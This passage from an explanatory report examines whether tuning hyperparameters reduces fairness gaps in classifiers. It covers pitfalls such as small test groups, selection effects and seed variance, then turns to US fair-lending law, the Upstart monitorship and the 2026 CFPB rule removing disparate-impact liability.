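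Nguyen and colleagues decided whether a method had fixed a case using a baseline called Fairea, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with a single label. Suppose a model is 85% accurate with a 10-point gap in selection rates, and a constant classifier is 75% accurate. Replacing half the predictions gives about 80% accuracy and a 5-point gap. A bias-reduction method should do better than that, so one that reached a 5-point gap with 79% accuracy would fail. They counted a case as fixed if the method narrowed the gap and either beat this baseline or also improved accuracy.

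Two of the four measures compare selection rates and two, EOD and AOD, compare error rates. Each pair accounts for 32 cases.

| Method | What it changes | Selection rates | Error rates | Total fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-AutoML | Settings and data preparation | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| FaX-AI | Influence of features that stand in for the group | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Equalized odds | Predictions | 16 | 21 | 37 |
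| Parfait-ML | Settings | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Reweighing | Weights of training records | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Auto-Sklearn | Settings and data preparation | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Reject option | Predictions near the cut-off | 17 | 6 | 23 |

Parfait-ML's seemingly middling total of 36 includes results on selection rates, which the tool does not try to improve. It searches for a low EOD and AOD, and on those two measures it fixed 23 of 32 cases, one fewer than FaX-AI and more than any of the other existing methods. Reweighing did better on selection rates than on error rates, so a developer who cared about selection rates would rank the two methods differently from one who cared about error rates.

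The results depended as much on the dataset as on the measure. Equalized odds, a post-processing method, fixed all 16 cases on Adult and none on Bank Marketing. Parfait-ML fixed four cases on Adult but 12 on each of German Credit and Titanic.

Fair-AutoML, the new method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, is itself a search over settings with fairness as a goal. It extends Auto-Sklearn, an automated tuner that optimises only for performance, and both had about an hour per run. The rise from 28 cases to 60 is therefore evidence for tuning, provided that the search measures the gap. However, the total of 60 counts a case as fixed if any of Fair-AutoML's four versions, each aimed at a different measure, succeeded (the best single version fixed 59). The search can also change how the data are prepared, so not all of the improvement comes from hyperparameters.

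Fair-AutoML minimises a cost, which is a weighted sum of the gap (with weight *β*) and the error rate (with weight 1 − *β*). It sets the first value of *β* from the original model's accuracy *a*, its gap *f*, and the accuracy *a*₀ of a constant classifier:

*β* = (*a* − *a*₀) ÷ (*a* − *a*₀ + *f*)

If the original model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a fairness gap of 0.09, and a constant classifier has an accuracy of 0.76, *β* starts at 0.5. The original model and the constant classifier then both have a weighted sum of 0.12, so the search has to find a model with a lower one. Each time it finds a model with a lower sum than the constant classifier, it raises *β* by 0.05, which gives fairness more weight. When it stops finding such models, it undoes the last increase. This is a sensible way to keep the weighted sum from selecting a useless model.

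A comparison on the Adult dataset used three algorithms from Parfait-ML's own benchmark. Fair-AutoML was more accurate with all three, but Parfait-ML had the smaller EOD with two. For decision trees, Fair-AutoML had an accuracy of 84.7% and an EOD of 3.6 points, while Parfait-ML had an accuracy of 81.7% and an EOD of 0.2 points.

### When the groups differ in their features

Tuning did worst in a comparison by four researchers at Discover Financial Services (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*). They measured unfairness by the Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If three people in group A score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three in group B score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the distance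 is 0.1.

Their post-processing method first works out which features contribute most to this distance. It then squeezes or stretches those features before the trained model reads them:

new value = reference point + (old value − reference point) ÷ *a*

With a reference point of 5 and *a* = 2, a value of 8 becomes 6.5, which halves any difference between groups in that feature. A Bayesian search sets *a* for each feature, and a final step recalibrates the scores. The model does not have to be retrained, and its predictions do not depend directly on a person's group.

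For comparison, they tuned gradient boosting with a similar search over the number of trees (40 to 250), the number of leaves, the depth and the learning rate. On three simulated datasets, tuning reduced bias slightly but lowered performance a lot, and their own method offered better trade-offs. They think this is because changing the settings does not address the source of the bias and mostly makes the model cruder.

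That explanation fits their simulations, where tuning could do little to help. The outcome depends on the sum of five features in the same way for both groups, and the groups differ only in how those features are distributed. The simulations have no false labels that a simpler model could avoid fitting and, unlike the degree example, no neglected evidence that a more flexible model could use. An accurate model will therefore show a gap between the groups' scores, and tuning can narrow it only by making the scores less accurate. I would expect tuning to do better where different features matter for different groups.

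Blanzeisky and Cunningham also had little success correcting underestimation by tuning, even though their experiments had linked it to regularization. Tuning improved underestimation by only 2%, and adding synthetic examples to the training data worked better. Hyperparameters apply to every record alike, whereas synthetic examples can be concentrated where a group has too few favourable records.

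### Comparing methods after tuning each one

Most of these studies compare a tuned model with a method that uses default settings or settings chosen for another purpose. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, show how much this can matter. They took seven in-processing methods for neural networks from an earlier benchmark. That benchmark had used a single group of settings, and its top-ranked method was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between a person's group and what the network learns.

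Ganesh and colleagues ran all seven methods on seven datasets while varying the batch size, learning rate and network size. On Adult, two other methods, including the prejudice remover that Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, matched HSIC under some settings and occasionally did better. With a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two that had not stood out gave good fairness scores.

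They then kept only the best trade-offs each method achieved under any setting. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit. Comparing a new method with its rivals under one configuration may therefore show only which method suits that configuration.

If the trade-offs are similar, a developer can choose a method on other grounds. On a large census dataset, HSIC took about 10 minutes to train, compared with just under seven for a simple penalty on the gap in selection rates. Ganesh and colleagues also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes among models of similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 17% with ordinary training, 28% with HSIC and 47% with adversarial debiasing, which trains the network against a second model trained to predict each person's group. A bank that has to justify individual decisions might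 care more about that difference than about improving EOD by another point.

Their study compares bias-reduction methods with each other, and leaves open whether a tuned network with no such method would have kept up.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, that tuning hardly affects which kind of method does best. They tested eight methods on differentially private synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones with added noise. The tests covered four datasets, three algorithms and 12 levels of privacy, with 20 repetitions. On a score that combines performance with either EOD or the gap in selection rates, post-processing beat pre-processing in 73% of comparisons and in-processing in 79%. Tuning the two in-processing methods, one of which was exponentiated gradient, improved some results but did not change the ranking of the three families.

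The two studies are compatible, because Ganesh and colleagues found small differences within one family, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi found larger ones between families. The second study also kept its underlying classifiers close to their default settings, so it did not test tuning as an alternative to post-processing. Private synthetic data may also favour post-processing, because those methods adjusted their predictions using real records, while the other families have to learn their corrections from noisy ones. However, a further check with private records gave the same ranking.

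The results here also depended on the measure. Across all eight methods, adding a fairness method reduced EOD by an average of 12 points and the gap in selection rates by nine, but increased the gap in accuracy by two.

Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* makes the most demanding comparison for ordinary data. They evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets and found that no other method they could test improved on the trade-offs available from post-processing. In most of the comparisons above, a method can look better simply because it started from a more accurate model. Cruz and Hardt address this by "unprocessing" each model, which means resetting its group cut-offs to the most accurate ones to see how good the underlying model was before any fairness limit. They can then compare methods that started from different models or stopped at different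 fairness gaps.

This makes an accurate, well-tuned model with group-specific cut-offs the baseline that fairness-aware tuning has to beat. In the degree example, that baseline is the depth-2 tree with 81% accuracy and no gap. None of the comparisons that favoured Parfait-ML included such a baseline.

The baseline requires the lender to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, which limits its practical use. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that US credit law prohibits the direct use of protected attributes in training a model, and they regard methods that depend on such attributes as unsuitable for lenders. A lender bound by this law has fewer alternatives to tuning, even if group-specific cut-offs would give a better trade-off.

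## Whether the effects hold on repetition and on new data

A lender that relies on tuning needs the smaller gap to persist among applicants who were not in the test data. Three kinds of chance can make a measured gap misleading:

- Training involves chance, so one configuration can produce different gaps with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.
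- The test data may include few people from one group, so a handful of decisions can change the result.
- A developer who tries many configurations and reports the smallest gap will often report a lucky one.

Whether an effect holds on repetition and whether it holds on new data need separate checks. Retraining with new seeds does not test how much the result depends on who happened to be in the test data. A margin of error that accounts only for the small size of a test group also leaves out the effect of choosing among many configurations.

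### Small test groups

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues held out 250 people from German Credit, but EOD depends only on the creditworthy ones, about 50 women and 125 men. Approving one more of these women would raise the women's true positive rate by 2 points.

If the two groups' true positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ creditworthy people, the standard error of the gap is

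√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

If both rates are 90%, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.09/50 + 0.09/125) = 0.050, or 5 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 10 points either way. Because EOD ignores the direction of a gap, a model that treated creditworthy men and women exactly alike in the wider population would still show an average EOD of about 4 points across tests of this size.

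A large dataset can have the same problem if the favourable outcome is rare in one group. A quarter of the Adult dataset is about 12,200 people, but only about 440 of them are high-earning women. With true positive rates near 60%, the margin on EOD is still about 5 points. The difference between two configurations tested on the same people usually has a smaller margin, because the models share many of their mistakes. To calculate that margin, a researcher needs each model's individual predictions, not just the two published averages.

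### Choosing among thousands of configurations

Suppose every configuration has a true gap of 10 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any one configuration then has about a 2% chance of showing an EOD of 1 point or less. Among 100 configurations with independent errors, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A developer who picked that one would report almost no gap, but new applicants would still face a gap of 10 points.

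In a real search the errors are not independent, because every configuration is tested on the same people, so there are fewer chances for a lucky result than the number of configurations suggests. But Parfait-ML kept an average of about 24,000 random forests on German Credit in each four-hour search. At that rate, even the six-minute searches in the comparison with exponentiated gradient would have kept about 600.

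Parfait-ML has no separate test set, so the gaps it reports come from the same people it used to choose each configuration. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, but these come from ten repeats on one fixed split, intended "to account for the randomness of search techniques". The default random forest on German Credit has an EOD of 11.6 points, plus or minus 0.0, although measuring it on a different 250 people would probably have changed the EOD by several points. The forest's seed probably also stayed the same across the repeats, since a new seed would usually change the trees.

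The tuned forest's EOD was 0.1 points, also plus or minus 0.0. All ten searches found a forest with almost no gap among the same 250 people, which is poor evidence that the gap would be near zero for anyone else. Even the 10-point margin would understate the uncertainty here, because it is valid only if nobody chose the forest for its small gap.

The large gaps on Adult are much harder to attribute to chance. The searches kept about 620 random forests on that dataset, and their EODs by sex spanned more than 27 points. If all these forests had the same true gap and independent errors, chance would typically spread their EODs over about 16 points, or less if they shared many errors. The evidence that poor settings can widen the gap on Adult is therefore stronger than the evidence that good settings can close it on German Credit.

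Separate test data avoids the selection problem. Cruz and colleagues used it in their bank-account fraud case, where the improvement in fairness largely survived.

### Tuning accuracy on the test set

For accuracy, tuning on the test set may do little harm. To measure the effect, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 neural networks across five tasks, with eight network designs per task. They repeated each experiment 30 times, each time with a new split of the data and 30 new random configurations. In each repeat, they picked one configuration by its validation accuracy and another by its test accuracy. The difference between the two configurations' test accuracies is the inflation from choosing on the test set.

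| Task | Test examples | Average inflation, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.0–1.6 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.7–1.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 509 | 1.3–2.8 |

The ranges cover the eight designs. In 35 of the 40 pairings of design and task, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same configuration in almost half of the repeats. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on 2,000 new photographs, those chosen on the test set no longer had an advantage.

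Rankings held up well when all 40 designs were tuned on the test set, with only two overtaking another. But 18 of the 40 gained at least one place when they were tuned on the test set and their rivals on validation data. The comparison between Parfait-ML and exponentiated gradient is closer to this second, unequal comparison, since only Parfait-ML chose its models by their results on the held-out records.

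Inflation is probably larger for group gaps than for accuracy. Fregonara and colleagues did not measure group gaps, but they generally found more inflation on smaller test sets, and a group gap has a much smaller effective sample than accuracy does. The EOD on German Credit is about as uncertain as an accuracy of 90% measured on 36 people. Its standard error is about 2.4 times that of accuracy on RTE, where inflation averaged 1.8 points. If inflation grows in proportion to the standard error, it would be more than 4 points for a search of 30 configurations. This estimate is crude because it assumes that configurations differ in fairness about as much, relative to the noise, as they do in accuracy.

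A small gap is also more likely to arise by chance than a high accuracy. Chance raises the best measured accuracy only if it affects a configuration that is already near the top. But any configuration can have a measured EOD of zero if random error cancels its true gap, and among many configurations with different true gaps, this will nearly always happen to some. Parfait-ML also builds new configurations from earlier ones, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that such searches could overfit the test set more than their random search did.

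Fairness can drop sharply on new data. In the 2020 COMPAS experiment by Cruz and colleagues, the fairness ratio fell by more than half on the test data.

### Random seeds

To isolate the effect of the random seed, a researcher has to keep the data and settings the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times per experiment on census income data, always with the same training and test records, and compared results for men and women. The average odds difference (AOD) varied widely from run to run, while the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, varied much less. Three bias-reduction methods did not remove the variation.

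The runs differed in the network's initial weights and in the random order of the training records. Ganesh and colleagues varied these separately and tracked AOD from epoch to epoch. AOD rose and fell almost together in runs that differed only in initial weights, with an average correlation of 0.94, but the correlation was 0.04 in runs that differed only in data order. Data order was therefore the main source of the variation, and the researchers found the same on an employment task and on CelebA photographs.

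The order of the training records matters because the latest batches immediately affect the network, especially for people whose predictions are least certain. High-earning women were the smallest group in the income data. Between epochs 100 and 300, after overall performance had settled, the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues controlled the fairness gap by changing the order of the training records. They trained finished networks for one more epoch, arranging the records so that the last batches had equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. Fairness improved about as much as with established bias-reduction methods. It got worse when the last batches had three low-earning women for every high-earning one. Neither arrangement changed the training data or any of the usual hyperparameters.

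If an experiment trains only one network at each of two learning rates, any difference in fairness may therefore come mostly from the different data orders. Repeating every run many times takes a lot of computation for large networks, but Ganesh and colleagues found that the spread of AOD across epochs 100 to 300 of a single run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. A developer can thus estimate how much AOD varies between seeds by measuring it at many late epochs of one run. However, picking the fairest of those epochs would bring back the selection problem.

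Hyperparameter settings can partly reduce the noise. Raising the rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, weakened the influence of data order, but data order still dominated at the highest rate tested (30%).

### Bias reduction and volatility

Methods designed to reduce bias can make fairness less stable. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues combined eight such methods with four kinds of ensemble (a model made up of several others). They used 13 datasets and tested each combination with five rounds of three-fold cross-validation. They measured volatility, which is how much the disparate impact ratio varied between these tests.

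The table compares single models with bagging, which combines copies of a model as a random forest combines trees. Each cell gives fairness, then volatility. Higher fairness and lower volatility are better.

| Bias reduction | Single model | Bagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42; 0.18 | 0.31; 0.08 |
| Pre-processing | 0.73; 0.38 | 0.54; 0.19 |
| In-processing | 0.87; 0.44 | 0.80; 0.28 |
| Post-processing | 0.53; 0.24 | 0.44; 0.08 |

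In single models, all three families improved fairness and increased volatility. Bagging reduced the volatility by between a third and two thirds, but also reduced fairness somewhat. The other ensembles reduced volatility less reliably. Boosting, for example, reduced it for in-processing but not for pre-processing.

Feffer and colleagues rescaled the results within each dataset before averaging them, so the figures are not ratios or percentage points. They also split the data so that the mix of groups and outcomes stayed nearly constant, which makes results more uniform. The mix would probably vary more among new applicants.

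The researchers turned their results into a chart that recommends a starting combination for a dataset of a given size and initial fairness. To test the chart, they rebuilt it 13 times, leaving out one dataset each time. Removing COMPAS or Adult changed none of the recommendations they checked. Removing German Credit changed all three recommendations for the fairest combination and all three for the most stable one. Because the chart's advice depends this much on one dataset of 1,000 records, it needs testing on other data before a bank relies on it.

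### Choices that nobody tuned

Developers also make many choices that aren't listed as hyperparameters. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) varied nine such choices for a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. These included which features to drop, how to group ages and incomes, which algorithm to use, how to split the data and where to set the cut-off. This gave 61,440 combinations, all with the algorithms' default hyperparameters. They measured the equalized odds difference as the largest gap between any two racial groups.

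The gap ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range, and was only weakly correlated with performance (0.15 with the F1 score). The method of splitting the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap, and the interaction between that method and the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. Results were very similar across five seeds.

Very small groups may explain the surprising finding that the split matters more than the algorithm. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the gap is measured between the two groups that differ most, so one or two predictions can decide the result. Each way of splitting puts different people in the test data, so much of the apparent effect of the splitting method could come from who those people were.

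Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and evaluated each one in 28 ways. They compared either all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, kept or excluded small groups, and used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9. One model they examined closely had a gap of 1.0 under their standard evaluation and 0 under another.

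Someone could deliberately make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". This can also happen without bad intent if a developer tries several sensible evaluations and remembers the reassuring one. Merging all minorities into one group gives a more stable estimate, but it can hide severe harm to a small group. When a group is tiny, it is better to report its size and admit that there is too little data to tell how the model treats it.

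### Data from later years

A configuration that is fair for this year's applicants may not be fair for next year's. Robles Herrera and colleagues built predictors that estimate AOD from a configuration's settings, and these worked well within a single year of census data. To see whether the predictors also work across years, the researchers trained one on configurations from one year and tested it on configurations from another. The table gives *R*² for their best method, starting from 2014.

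| Algorithm | Sex, to 2015 | Sex, to 2018 | Race, to 2015 | Race, to 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | below 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.62 | below 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.54 | below 0 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | below 0 | below 0 | 0.39 | below 0 |
| Decision tree | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

For sex, the relationship between settings and AOD barely changed between years in discriminant analysis and logistic regression, but for decision trees it did not carry over even one year. Across all the pairs of years tested, *R*² was below zero in 8 of 20 cases when the years were one apart and in 12 of 20 when they were three or four apart.

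These failures may be less serious than they look for someone who only wants to find the fairest configuration. If three configurations have AODs of 6, 8 and 10 points in the new year and the predicted values are 11, 13 and 15, the ranking is perfect, but *R*² is about −8 because every prediction is 5 points too high. Robles Herrera and colleagues do not report how well the rankings held, so the fair settings of 2014 could still have been among the fairer ones in 2018.

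Their 80/20 split within each year also divides configurations rather than people. A high *R*² on this split means the predictor accurately estimates the AOD that Parfait-ML would measure on its held-out records, including any part due to chance.

### A sound protocol

A researcher can guard against all of these problems in one experiment, at the cost of more computation:

1. Before training anything, write down the fairness measure, the groups, the favourable outcome and the population to test on. This prevents a later choice among 28 evaluations.
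2. Count the people that the measure depends on. With true positive rates near 90%, a margin of 3 points on EOD requires about 770 qualified people from each group in the test data.
3. Set aside an outer test set, keeping the same mix of groups and outcomes in each part. Tune on the remaining records, using a validation set or cross-validation within them.
4. Train each promising configuration with several seeds, changing the data order as well as the initial weights, and choose by the average accuracy and gap.
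5. Test the chosen configuration once on the outer test set, alongside the default and any rival method. Tune the rivals with the same care.
6. Repeat the whole process, including the search, with new outer splits.

Nested cross-validation is useful when data is scarce because it also rotates the outer test set, so every record is tested once. Each rotation may choose a different configuration, so the result describes the tuning procedure rather than a single model. On German Credit, this would test all of the roughly 200 creditworthy women and 500 creditworthy men, reducing the margin of error on EOD from about 10 points to about 5. Repeating the procedure with new splits would average out chance differences between splits, but it would not reduce that margin much because it would reuse the same 1,000 people.

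The results should include a confidence interval for each group's true positive rate as well as the gap. Suppose a model approves 45 of 50 creditworthy women and 113 of 125 creditworthy men. Its EOD is only 0.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true positive rate is about 79% to 96% for women and 84% to 94% for men, so the model could be rejecting a much larger share of creditworthy women than men. To show how uncertain the difference between a tuned model's gap and the default's is, the researcher can resample the people in the test set many times, recalculate both gaps each time, and report the range of the differences.

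If the records are dated, the outer test set should come from the latest period, as in the fraud experiments by Pombal and colleagues. A bank that retrains its model every year would need to repeat the hyperparameter search each time, because settings that gave a small fairness gap on last year's data may not do so on this year's.

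## How lenders search for less discriminatory models

US lenders have long had a legal reason to compare many versions of the same model. A lender whose model produces a racial gap in approvals could be liable if another model would have met its needs with a smaller gap. In 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator stopped interpreting the main credit discrimination law this way. Lawsuits are challenging the change, and some other laws still allow such claims.

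### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute. A lender would normally break this rule by using race, or a variable that merely stands in for race, as an input to its model.

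Disparate impact is harm from a neutral-looking practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a claim proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that the lender's model produces a gap between groups, for example in approval rates.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
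3. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another model that would meet the same need with a smaller gap.

The model in the earlier lending example approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and is 79% accurate. If an applicant produced an equally accurate model that approved 50% of group A and 38% of group B, the lender could lose at the third step.

A lender can reduce this risk by looking for a less discriminatory model first. It trains many models with different features and hyperparameters, then compares their accuracy and the gaps between groups. Federal examiners came to expect this search. According to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the bureau's reviews of lenders' models included whether the lenders had searched for less discriminatory alternatives.

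The law has never specified how accurate an alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that some courts and regulators have asked for an "equally effective" alternative and others for an "approximately equally effective" one. So lenders use their own rules of thumb. Some accept a loss of one or two percentage points on their main performance measure, and others accept any model that outperforms an earlier version of their system.

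### The search at Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage applicants of colour. The three organisations agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor.

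The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), applied the three steps. For the first, it used the disparate impact ratio with a threshold of 0.90, stricter than the usual 0.80, and required the gap to be statistically significant. Women, Hispanic applicants and Black applicants all had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90.

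The monitor then searched by using an optimisation method to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and by tuning the model's hyperparameters. It compared the resulting models by their gaps and by Upstart's error score, which covers default and early repayment. Most of them had far too much error or did not narrow the gap. The table compares two of the others with Upstart's existing model.

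| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error score (lower is better) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The public version omits the approval ratios to protect commercial information, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap Model 2 closed. The profit figures also need care because they are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which makes any other model look worse. Relman Colfax had evidence that the existing model overpredicted defaults, and nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

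Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct revenue. Its partners would have borne most of any loss from bad loans.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) also says that the monitor never checked whether Model 2 would predict risk less accurately for some groups than for others.

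### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its standard for acceptable accuracy. The monitor had estimated the standard error of the existing model's average error score at 10 points. It proposed accepting any alternative model that had an average within that range and met the other conditions. Upstart wanted instead to compare the two models directly on the same test data.

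An invented example shows why the two approaches can disagree. Suppose that a lender tests both models on five sets of loans.

| Error score | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing model | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative | 105 | 125 | 95 | 115 | 135 | 115 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor's range is 103 to 117 and the alternative passes. The alternative fails under Upstart's method because it is 5 points worse than the existing model on every set.

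Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is more accurate. The monitor argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business. But a standard error does not measure that either, because it shrinks as the lender tests on more data, while the cost of each extra point of error stays the same. With 15 test sets instead of five, Relman Colfax calculated a range of about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2 would only just have passed using that range.

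The monitor also argued that a lender can't plausibly object to a loss of accuracy that it ignores in other circumstances. This argument is reasonable, but it may favour Upstart here. Upstart typically updates its model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, which suggests that it considers 4.8 points worth having.

In a further experiment that supports the monitor, a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative were trained on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where the alternative did better on two of five subsets. However, the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to drop, so the later loans had indirectly influenced the alternative's design.

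In its final report, the monitor, Relman Colfax, warned that a lender will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative model if it must match the measured accuracy of the current one. Even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. It said its method could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

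### What should count as an alternative

Legal scholars and computer scientists have tried to define the third step more precisely. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed a formal search, which Laufer and colleagues summarise. The goal is to find a linear model with a smaller gap on a fixed dataset, while limiting both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The search uses mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

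Given enough time, this kind of method can prove that no better linear model exists for those records, which ordinary tuning cannot do. But the proof would not cover other types of model, such as random forests, or applicants outside the dataset.

Laufer and colleagues argue that no definition of a less discriminatory model can rely on measured results alone. Their example is a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old records and approves everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap in approval rates between groups of later applicants, but it is useless. A lender can expose such a rule during development by testing it on held-out records, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides have seen all the data, so there are no held-out records left to test it on.

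They therefore propose that courts ask how a model is likely to perform on future applicants, using a standard of reasonableness. One consideration is how much more complex the alternative is than the original, and hyperparameters would be useful evidence of this. If an applicant's alternative needed much deeper trees or a much weaker penalty than the lender's model, a court would have more reason to suspect that it had merely fitted the available records.

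They also prove that, in most reasonable settings, some other classifier has a smaller gap and is at least as accurate. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They think this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in practice, because a lender needs only a better model, not the best one. When they randomly generated alternatives of the same type as an existing model, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

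*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the lender's model, and better in at least one of these respects. Upstart's Model 2 would probably not qualify, because its error score is higher. The paper's statistical test assumes that no such alternative exists unless there is enough evidence against this, so inconclusive data would favour the lender.

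### Hyperparameters and features

The Upstart reports show that hyperparameter tuning was part of a real search, but not what it contributed. The monitor could tune the model with all of its variables or with a smaller selection, and it reported only the combined results. The smaller gaps in Models 2 and 4 may be mainly due to dropping variables.

The documented changes to Upstart's own model mostly concern features. Before the monitor began testing, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that these colleges and the others had the same average.

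A lender could separate the effects of hyperparameters and features by comparing four models: the existing one, one with new hyperparameters, one with fewer variables, and one with both changes. It would need to choose each by the same rule and test all four on the same later loans. Without such a comparison, the benefit of changing hyperparameters in lending has to be inferred from studies on other data, such as Parfait-ML's finding that logistic regressions with nearly the same accuracy on the Adult dataset had very different fairness gaps.

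### The federal rule of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can direct the agencies that enforce one. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the change as proposed.

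The CFPB issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives its effective date as 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page says that the rule removed the "effects test" and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the CFPB concluded this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action.

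The change removed part of the legal basis for the monitor's approach at Upstart. The test in the old official commentary was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact, and the monitor relied on that wording to justify accepting a small loss of accuracy. The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for protected attributes and are meant to help or harm people on that basis.

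The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. Upstart had proposed such a programme during its dispute, to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington, DC, on 27 May, argues that the regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977 and that Congress rejected bills to restrict it in the 1990s. The other plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for reducing bias in credit models, and BLDS, a consultancy that had worked on the Upstart monitorship. Both companies say they have lost work because lenders now want less fair-lending analysis. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National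 Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October, challenging the same changes.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still have a reason under federal law to search for less discriminatory models, while lenders that offer only personal loans may not.

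### State law and the dispute over searching

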